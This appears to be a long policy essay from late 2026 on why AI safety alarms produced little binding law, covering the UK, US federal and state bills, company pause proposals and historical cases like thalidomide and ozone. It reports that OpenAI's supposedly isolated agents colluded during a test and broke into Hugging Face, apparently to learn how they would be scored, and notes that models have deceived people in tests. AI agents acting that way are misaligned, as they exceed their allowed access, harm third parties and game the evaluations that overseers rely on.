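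### Burnham's warning

On 30 November 2026 Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He quoted a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) had written the day before and his office published that afternoon. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could outgrow people's ability to oversee and control it. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the institute also said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham said that it was not "all doom" and that he didn't want to be alarmist.

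Some of the institute's concern rests on measurements. It had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Doubling every five months means more than fivefold growth in a year, compared with less than threefold at eight months (own calculation). This is good evidence of faster progress in hacking, but less direct evidence that AI will soon improve itself without people, a prospect the institute said had "come a lot closer".

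The government set out its response in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. When Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, he wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The Budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham also promised to pass a cybersecurity bill that would make providers of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill would be binding on hospitals, power companies and data centres, but he announced no law on the development of frontier AI.

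Much of this resembles 2023, with a worried prime minister, an international declaration and more money for testing. The main difference is that Sunak heard the warning largely from company heads and campaigners, while Burnham heard it from government scientists whose institute exists partly because of the earlier alarm. Ministers can question those scientists and ask for their data. The institute may be inclined to find danger because it studies it, but it stated its uncertainty plainly.

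The institute still depends on the companies' goodwill. After the Bletchley summit, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark praised it for testing models as quickly as a start-up would. In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. No British law required the company to hand it over. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a committee asked ministers, in a letter published by the UK Parliament, whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The committee also raised concern about Matt Clifford, Sunak's former summit representative, who had been chairing a government research agency and had accepted a lobbying job.

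### What lasted, and why

| Measure | What it rested on | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Act's systemic-risk duties | A statute | In force, with fines possible since August |
| British institute | Staff, funding and usefulness to ministers | Renamed, still testing models |
| American institute | The same, with less money | Renamed twice, on about $10 million a year |
| Executive Order 14110 | The president's signature | Revoked in January 2025 |
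| Bletchley Declaration | Governments' word | Never withdrawn, but binds nobody |
| British law on powerful AI | A manifesto promise | Not introduced by the government |

The order and the AI Act fared differently mainly because the order was much easier to undo. A president can cancel a predecessor's order immediately. To remove the European duties, the Commission would have to propose a new law, and the Parliament and a large majority of national governments would have to agree. The same process can also be used to weaken a statute. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses, though it left the systemic-risk duties on schedule.

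The institutes have no such protection. The British one is part of a government department, and a minister could close it without asking Parliament. Like the asteroid search, it costs little and has no power over companies, which probably helped it last, although the lack of power also limits what it can do. It gives officials expertise they would otherwise lack, and ministers who cared more about security than safety could change its name and some of its work without giving up the staff. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that other governments now see it as a model, and that even the Trump administration considered vetting AI models in a somewhat similar way.

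The American institute outlasted the administration that created it, but its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). An institute with so little funding can survive and still fall behind the companies it is supposed to examine.

The Bletchley Declaration had little force of its own, but the series of meetings that governments agreed to there led to a scientific report and a set of company promises that had some effect. The first full report, published in January 2025, drew on about 100 experts, with advisers from 30 countries, the UN and the EU. At the Seoul meeting, companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta promised to publish plans for keeping the risks from their models tolerable.

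These are only six cases, and some of the results depended on elections. Biden's order might still be in force if Harris had won in 2024. The strongest pattern is that the warnings led to binding law only in the European Union, where legislators already had a bill and could add a few articles to it. In Britain and the United States, supporters of regulation had to start from nothing, and politicians lost interest before a law was passed.

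## Why has the alarm of 2026 produced so little binding law in the United States?

By early December 2026, after five months of break-ins, resignations and warnings, Congress had passed no law restricting frontier AI. The federal response was an accord that companies can break without penalty, talks with China, and an officially voluntary testing programme. The binding American rules written for frontier models come from the states, and they mostly require companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

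Opposition from President Trump and the Republican leaders of Congress best explains why there isn't even a modest federal law. It doesn't explain why nobody has passed a strong law, since Democratic states have also preferred mild measures. People who want more than disclosure still disagree about what else the law should require.

### From a break-in to a bill

During a security test between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test would be scored. In the letter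 "Pacing the Frontier", published about a week after OpenAI's disclosure, AI company employees asked for the means to slow development.

Many members of Congress spoke up only after a resignation. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote that AI's developers sincerely feared it "could kill us all" before 2030. Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that within three days dozens of members, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bipartisan bill to make developers build in a "kill switch" so a person could turn an AI system off. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed a select committee.

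Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed no sign of hurrying. The House had four working days left before the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centres. Some Democrats weren't persuaded either. One senior committee member told Solender that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their credibility.

On 12 September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must slow down enough for safety work to keep up. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him, but Trump refused, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. By the end of the month, Sanders and the Texas Democrat Greg Casar had published their bill, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI, and six companies had signed an accord at the White House.

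### What force do the federal measures have?

| Measure | Date in 2026 | What it does or would do | Legal force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | June | Sets up a testing programme for frontier models | Voluntary on paper |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July | Would require safety plans and outside audits | None, because Congress has not passed it |
| Sanders–Casar bill | 23 September | Would ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI | None, because it is still in committee |
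| US–China dialogue | 25 September | Creates a channel for reporting AI incidents and further talks | None over developers |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September | Commits companies to internal controls and outside auditors | None, because it is voluntary |

The executive order is harder to classify than the others. Trump signed it before the Hugging Face break-in, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted him to make testing compulsory. A former member of Trump's White House staff argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that companies already had no real choice. Soon after the signing, the administration revoked public access to Anthropic's latest model, Fable, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a few American companies, apparently at the government's request. The same post says that even the administration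 didn't know what a developer had to do to win approval.

If this account is right, the government restrained frontier AI more directly in 2026 than any disclosure law could. But the restraint depended on officials' discretion. A company could not know in advance how to satisfy them, the public could not check their reasons, and Trump could change his mind at any time. By November Anthropic was releasing new versions of Fable.

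The Accord has even less force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, described such commitments as close to no regulation and called for Congress to license frontier AI before its makers sold shares to the public. Anthropic still listed its shares on 19 November.

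The Sanders–Casar bill (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) is by far the strictest proposal. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the same threshold as the second tier of Europe's AI Act, and sets penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Work on advanced AI would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence issued safety rules. Developers would then have to submit their plans before building a model and get the department's approval before releasing it.

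According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the ban would also extend beyond superintelligence to "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify the system's own functions. A broad reading could cover existing models, some of which have deceived people in tests. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. Federal agencies often take a year or more to write a major rule, and the agency responsible for this one would first have to hire its staff. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety, praised Casar and Sanders for taking the danger seriously but did not endorse the ban.

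No committee has sent the bill to a vote of either chamber. It will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so Sanders will have to introduce it again.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), by California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, is a more likely basis for compromise. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers would publish their safety plans and have outsiders audit them every year. The very largest would also have to hire a private organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether those plans were good enough. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* puts the cut-off for this duty at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The bill would also allow emergency restrictions on a model that poses an imminent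 risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lobbyists have backed parts of the bill, but Congress has not passed it either.

### What the states passed and what they gave up

California's legislature had passed a strong bill, SB 1047, two years earlier. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, saying that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security". Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which left out the most demanding parts of SB 1047.

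| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required | Required |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Forbidden | Not forbidden |
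| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation |

For a model that costs $1 billion in computing, the largest fine for a first violation would have been $100 million under SB 1047 but is $1 million under SB 53 (own calculation). SB 1047 would also have made a company answer for whether its model was safe enough to release. SB 53 mainly requires a company to explain how it makes that decision, follow its own published plan and report what goes wrong. These requirements still have some value, because a regulator can punish false statements and a legislature can learn from the reports.

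New York also weakened its bill before it became law. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations, and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Companies must still report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

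Some legislators have looked for a stronger check short of a state licence. California's SB 813 began in 2025 as a plan to have state-approved private bodies certify AI models and to give developers that earned a certificate some protection from lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers are a similar idea. Illinois legislators also took up a frontier AI bill, SB 315.

States can also weaken their AI laws after passing them. Colorado adopted a broad AI law in 2024, mainly to prevent discrimination. In May 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it, Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new version removed important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

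The White House has opposed AI safety legislation even in Utah, where Republicans run the state. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator who once worked at Google, proposed requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. His bill cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill died in the Senate. Republican voters don't seem to have minded Fiefia's views, since he unseated a state senator in June with 69.5% of the primary vote. He plans to bring the bill back.

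### The fight to override the states

A federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. A federal "ceiling" stops states from requiring more than Congress does, while a "floor" sets a minimum that states can exceed. If Congress gave companies 15 days to report an incident, a ceiling would cancel New York's 72-hour rule and a floor would leave it in place.

AI companies and their allies have sought federal limits on state AI regulation since 2025. In May of that year, the House approved a budget package that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports thought California's SB 1047 was one of the main reasons for the moratorium, even though Governor Newsom had already vetoed that bill (Hendrix (2025), in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*). The Senate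 voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the package.

Trump then tried to bypass Congress. In December 2025, through Executive Order 14365, he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state ones. Neither step is a statute, and opponents say neither can cancel a state law.

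In Congress, preemption of state law became something to trade for safety rules. A bipartisan draft in June combined federal standards with a three-year block on state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That month, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing such a block. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would have barred new state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, which make up most of what the states have done. On 19 November, after the Democrats' election victory, Trahan published an outline that would instead make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed.

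The industry argues that different state rules waste money. Its trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Most of those laws have nothing to do with frontier models, so the count is weak evidence of the burden on a company like OpenAI. CCIA's economist estimated that preempting state rules would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that nearly all of that comes from his assumption that companies would adopt AI faster.

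Governors of both parties want Washington to deal with national and international AI risks while states govern how people use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. This division makes sense for extinction, which no state can prevent alone. But if Congress overrode the states before passing strong rules of its own, the country would have less protection than it has now.

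### Which explanations hold up?

California and New York passed binding AI rules despite the conditions usually blamed for federal inaction. Their legislators also have other priorities, experts disagree there too, and companies can hire lobbyists in Sacramento and Albany as easily as in Washington. The comparison is rough, but the most obvious difference is that Democrats control both state governments, while Republicans controlled the White House and Congress in 2026.

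Presidential opposition therefore explains a lot. Trump hasn't had to veto an AI safety bill because his party's leaders in Congress never sent him one. In Utah his administration helped stop a bill he had no formal power to block. But Congress also has obstacles that most states lack, especially the 60 votes needed to end debate in the Senate, so a president who favoured regulation might also have failed to get a law passed. Biden had to use an executive order for the same reason.

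Trump's main public argument is the rivalry with China. At the United Nations in September he said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that America was far ahead. This is a serious objection to a pause that China doesn't join, and Casar acknowledged that some people in the industry had raised it. It helps explain why a pause has little support in Washington. It is a much weaker objection to audits or incident reports, which take little of a developer's time, so it doesn't explain why Congress hasn't required developers to report accidents. Amodei shares the concern about China but still wants compulsory testing, and he supports limits on selling advanced chips abroad as another way to keep America's lead.

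Money probably matters, but its effect is hard to measure. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in 2025 with backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. Lobbyists don't always win. The CCIA asked the governor of Connecticut to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it. The industry also failed to get preemption, its main goal in Congress. This suggests the companies are better at stopping laws than at passing them, which fits the theory that opponents have the easier task.

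Competing priorities give leaders a reason to put AI off. ABC News' *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (2026) reports that the new House leaders intend to begin with healthcare and the war in Iran. Many Democrats who called AI urgent in September were already talking about taking it up in 2027. Low salience is a less certain explanation, because polls disagree about how much AI mattered to voters in November. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans in the NBC News exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

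Disagreement about remedies hinders strong laws more than weak ones. Nearly everyone who wants regulation can accept incident reports. Beyond that, Sanders wants a ban, and Trahan wants licensed private verifiers. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants the government to review the most advanced models itself. Others would rely on lawsuits or on a federal charter like the ones banks need. A legislator who supports one of these can sincerely oppose the others, and the companies don't have to defeat a proposal that supporters of regulation are already arguing over.

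Congress has also had very little time. Less than three months passed between Coxon's resignation and Sanders's speech of 2 December, and members spent much of that time campaigning. After the veto of SB 1047, California took a year to enact a weaker law, even with a legislature that wanted one. Congress's failure to act by December is therefore only weak evidence that it won't act at all.

### What the companies did and asked for

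Without a federal law, companies themselves set the most visible limits on frontier AI in late 2026. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September to work on safety. On 30 November, Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. Smaller research projects continued. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and related work and that the company was transferring over 100 more. They found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

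Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, though safety and security research can continue during that time. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, a period that a qualified agency could extend.

The idea of a waiting period addresses a practical problem with banning recursive self-improvement, which is deciding what to prohibit. AI companies have used AI for years to speed up the mathematics on their chips and write code for sorting data, and few people would call that dangerous. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor with no human involvement. Amodei thinks a waiting period is a workable compromise because it lets companies keep using AI in research while giving people time to study each new model before it helps build another.

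The waiting period is one of five principles he proposed for federal law. Companies would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. Independent testers would check the model, and evaluators with nearly the same access as employees would check the company. The government could stop training or release if a model's safeguards did not match its abilities. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness and states to remain free to go further in most areas. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as saying a federal bill "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling".

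These requests go beyond what Anthropic asked for in June. The June framework would have companies publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. It also included a system for assigning auditors so that companies could not choose the most lenient one. The newer proposals focus more on what happens inside a company before release, which matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, not a public product.

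OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's essay. Altman and Brockman called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, and said these limits could rise as safeguards improve. They argued that people could lose control of even a system that shares human values if they no longer understood it. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

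Before passing each threshold of ability, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate, starting with proof that they can still monitor what their models do. OpenAI suggests measuring ability partly by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI has promised to publish its own results over time, although NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) notes that they are commercially sensitive.

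Perplexity would be an awkward legal standard because, as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits, it is hard to compare between companies and misses the improvement models get from reasoning step by step. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that OpenAI's proposal gives governments no specific role and doesn't say where the first limit would be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. OpenAI's June plan for federal regulation was also vague about enforcement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the plan described preemption much more fully than the measurements, thresholds and assessors needed to make the safeguards work.

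### Too weak, or too convenient for large companies?

Amodei calls a six-week training delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated instead how much the measures would delay dangerous AI. In his group's model, the six-week training delay would postpone it by only two or three days, mainly because other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. A 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and they depend on a model that nobody can test in advance.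 They still show how a delay can hurt a company commercially while adding little time for safety work.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish critic of the AI race, was harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he assumes that after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, the company could no longer stop AI. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. Six of the legally required waits Amodei proposes would add up to 12 to 18 months (own calculation), much longer than Lifland's estimate. The estimates probably differ because Häggström assumes no progress during the waits, when in practice researchers could keep working with older models.

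Both critics want a halt. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then try to negotiate a worldwide slowdown. If China refused, he would resume at the slowest pace that kept America ahead. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop even if its rivals won't. Amodei replies that a company that stops loses its influence over the others. Recent events give his argument some support. Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so OpenAI's pause in September evidently did not persuade everyone to slow down.

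Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check its delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders never saw the original training date, and that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its October share sale. The prospectus is fairly good evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement to investors can lead to prosecution. But it also shows that the decision was weeks old when Amodei announced it. The company decides for itself where safety research ends and work on better models begins, so the 14-day rule will be hard to enforce unless the evaluators can also see where it draws that line. Anthropic also has a strong reason to keep any pause short, because it has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, most of which it cannot cancel.

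Critics who want less regulation distrust the proposals for a different reason. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complained that Amodei, who had thought hard about making AI trustworthy, had given no thought to making regulators trustworthy. He also thinks that rules only large companies can afford to follow will let those companies shut out newcomers. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a similar worry from Matt Schruers, the head of the CCIA, who said that inconsistent state rules are especially expensive for small businesses.

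Le Pogam's first point is a good one. The confusion over Fable in June shows what can happen when officials can hold back a model but have no published standard. His second point is weaker when applied to the current bills, because a start-up that spends $50 million on AI is far below the FRONTIER Act's $10 billion cut-off for verification. The greater danger may be a shortage of verifiers. Amuse on X imagines a system in which only three firms qualify and every appointment takes nine months, so a growing company runs out of money while it waits. Congress could reduce this risk with deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal.

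Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts that they would have much effect as written. A company could satisfy the letter of the law by producing a reassuring risk report and passing easy tests. He believes that Anthropic has already written one safety document to comply with SB 53 and another that it actually uses. The effect of a federal law modelled on these principles would therefore depend heavily on who sets the standard and whether that person can refuse permission, and Trahan and Gottheimer disagree on both.

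### What the new Congress can change

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. ABC News' *Democrats take the House* (2026) reports that they plan a wide range of investigations. By 7 November they had 54 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44, with Alaska and Mississippi undecided. That is enough to choose committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor, but it is six short of the 60 votes needed to end debate and 13 short of the 67 needed to override a veto, or four and 11 short if they win both undecided seats (own calculation).

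Democrats have proposed several measures. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes a framework by Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, that calls for enforceable federal standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Trahan wants a law that makes developers liable when their AI does something that would be illegal for a person. Some members want to go further, including Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, who said that a pause and a ban on superintelligence should be the party's first priority, according to MeriTalk.

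Trump has written that he is "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", so he would probably veto an AI bill passed mainly with Democratic votes. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, still thinks a law is much more likely than people expect. He told Reuters that a crisis could overcome the president's opposition, or that Democrats could add AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass each year, such as the defence budget (*Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress*, AsiaOne, 2026). The second route favours short, limited provisions that enough Republicans can accept, such as a rule on reporting incidents, rather than a new department with power over every frontier model.

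Democrats can investigate AI companies without Trump or Republican votes. In October, their senior committee members asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, but the companies were free to refuse. From January, committees under Democratic control can subpoena documents and make executives testify under oath. This would not limit what the companies build, but it could give legislators evidence that they now get only when a company chooses to share it or an employee resigns.

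## When has alarm about a technology led to rules that worked?

Congress has been slow to regulate frontier AI, but several past alarms about technology also took years to lead to rules. Four well-documented cases are the American drug law passed after the thalidomide scandal, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, the safeguards for early genetic engineering, and the ban on nuclear tests above ground. The ozone treaty is the clearest success. The drug law removed many useless medicines but probably delayed some good ones, and the genetic engineering rules guarded against a danger that turned out to be tiny. The test ban reduced radioactive fallout but did not slow the arms race.

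| Case | Alarm | Proposal at hand | Rule | Time from alarm to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | News reports, July 1962 | Senator Kefauver's drug bill | US drug amendments, October 1962 | 3 months |
| Ozone layer | Scientific paper, 1974; Antarctic ozone hole, 1985 | Framework treaty of March 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 13 years from the paper, 2 from the hole |
| Genetic engineering | Scientists' letter, July 1974 | Containment methods used for dangerous germs | Federal research guidelines, June 1976 | 2 years |
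| Nuclear fallout | Castle Bravo test, March 1954 | Draft treaties discussed since 1958 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | 9 years |

### Thalidomide and the American drug law

In 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee began hearings on the drug industry. Witnesses complained that companies made small changes to old drugs, exaggerated what the new versions could do and sold them at high prices. A 1938 law required a company to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. If the agency didn't object within 60 days, or 180 at most, the company could start selling the drug. Kefauver wanted companies to prove that their drugs were effective, but by the summer of 1962 his bill was losing momentum.

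Thalidomide was a sedative that many pregnant women in Europe and elsewhere took for nausea. It caused severe defects in an estimated 10,000 or more babies, many of them born with shortened or missing limbs. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had kept it off the American market because she thought the company's tests were inadequate. But the law let companies give unapproved drugs to doctors for research with almost no supervision, and the American distributor had sent out more than 2.5 million tablets, which about 20,000 patients had taken. Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* says that Senator Estes Kefauver alerted the press in July 1962 to revive his drug regulation bill. President Kennedy signed it on 10 October.

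Few American babies were harmed. The encyclopedia gives a total of 17. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* gives ten, counting only babies whose mothers took American-supplied tablets in the first three months of pregnancy.

The new law only partly addressed the scandal. The old law had already kept thalidomide from going on sale, and requiring proof of effectiveness would not have stopped it, since it worked as a sedative. The new controls on experiments were more relevant. Companies now had to submit their plans for human tests to the FDA, which could change or stop them, and researchers generally had to get patients' consent. The law also required officials to approve a drug before it went on sale, whereas previously it could be sold if the agency did nothing.

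The FDA also had to review the drugs it had approved for safety alone between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. This is good evidence that Kefauver had described a real problem, though some of those products may have failed because nobody had paid for proper tests.

The best-known criticism came from the Chicago-school economist Sam Peltzman. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), he found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new chemical formulas a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To check whether the law was responsible, he built a model that predicted the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. He fitted it to the years before the law, then used it to estimate how many new drugs companies would have introduced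 afterwards without the law. The estimate was about 41 a year, so he attributed the whole drop to the law.

He then calculated that patients saved roughly $100 million a year by not buying ineffective drugs, but lost $300 million to $400 million because there were fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million because weaker competition raised prices. The net loss was like a 5% to 10% tax on medicines.

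The FDA replied at Senate hearings in 1973 that the decline had started before the law. New drugs had indeed fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, but Peltzman's model had accounted for that fall. The agency also argued that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same. Peltzman answered that officials had judged importance subjectively, and that an unpublished version of their list did show a significant change.

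A comparison with Britain supports Peltzman on the number of new drugs. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. A worldwide decline in discoveries alone should not have halved the American number relative to Britain's. But Peltzman's claim that the law caused the entire drop is less secure, because he fitted his model to only 15 years of data.

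Peltzman's estimate of the benefits is weaker. He reasoned that doctors who had been fooled by exaggerated claims would prescribe a drug less after a few years' experience with it. He found little sign of this and concluded that there had been little waste. But a doctor who never notices that a drug is useless will keep prescribing it, and Peltzman's method would count those prescriptions as evidence that it works. Senator Gaylord Nelson, who ran the hearings, made a similar objection. Peltzman had also used expert ratings of drugs instead of sales and reported that his conclusion did not change.

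The pharmacologist William Wardell used specific drugs to argue that slow approval deprived American patients of useful treatments. Britain had two heart drugs, practolol and oxprenolol, that some patients with asthma or heart failure could take when they could not tolerate the American alternative. The FDA approved no new heart drugs from 1968 to 1972, partly because a single suspicious official could block them. In 1974 the agency withdrew its claim that Americans were missing nothing, and Wardell said that its reviews had become much better. But one of his examples also came to show the value of caution. Practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal linings, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

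Seidman explains that the FDA leaned towards delay because the victims of a bad drug can testify before Congress, while patients who die waiting for a good one usually don't know that it exists. One FDA commissioner could not find a single congressional hearing into a failure to approve a drug. The 1962 law protected patients, but it also gave officials much more reason to fear approving a bad drug than delaying a good one.

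### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from the sun's ultraviolet radiation. These chemicals seemed harmless, and companies used them in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. But CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees their chlorine, which acts as a catalyst, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground, causing skin cancer and damaging crops.

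The idea that CFCs could damage the ozone layer was at first a well-reasoned hypothesis, and nobody had observed any damage. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised to stop production if credible research showed a serious threat, but it asked the government to wait two or three years for the science. Its spokesman warned that industries connected with CFCs employed 200,000 Americans.

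*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) recounts that many consumers stopped buying CFC sprays before the federal ban, and that Johnson Wax gave up CFCs in 1975, followed by other large companies. Oregon banned CFCs in spray cans, and in 1978 the federal government banned most such uses nationwide. This was a sensible first step because spray cans were the largest use of CFCs and the easiest to replace. World production stayed below its 1974 peak until 1983, although much of Europe did little.

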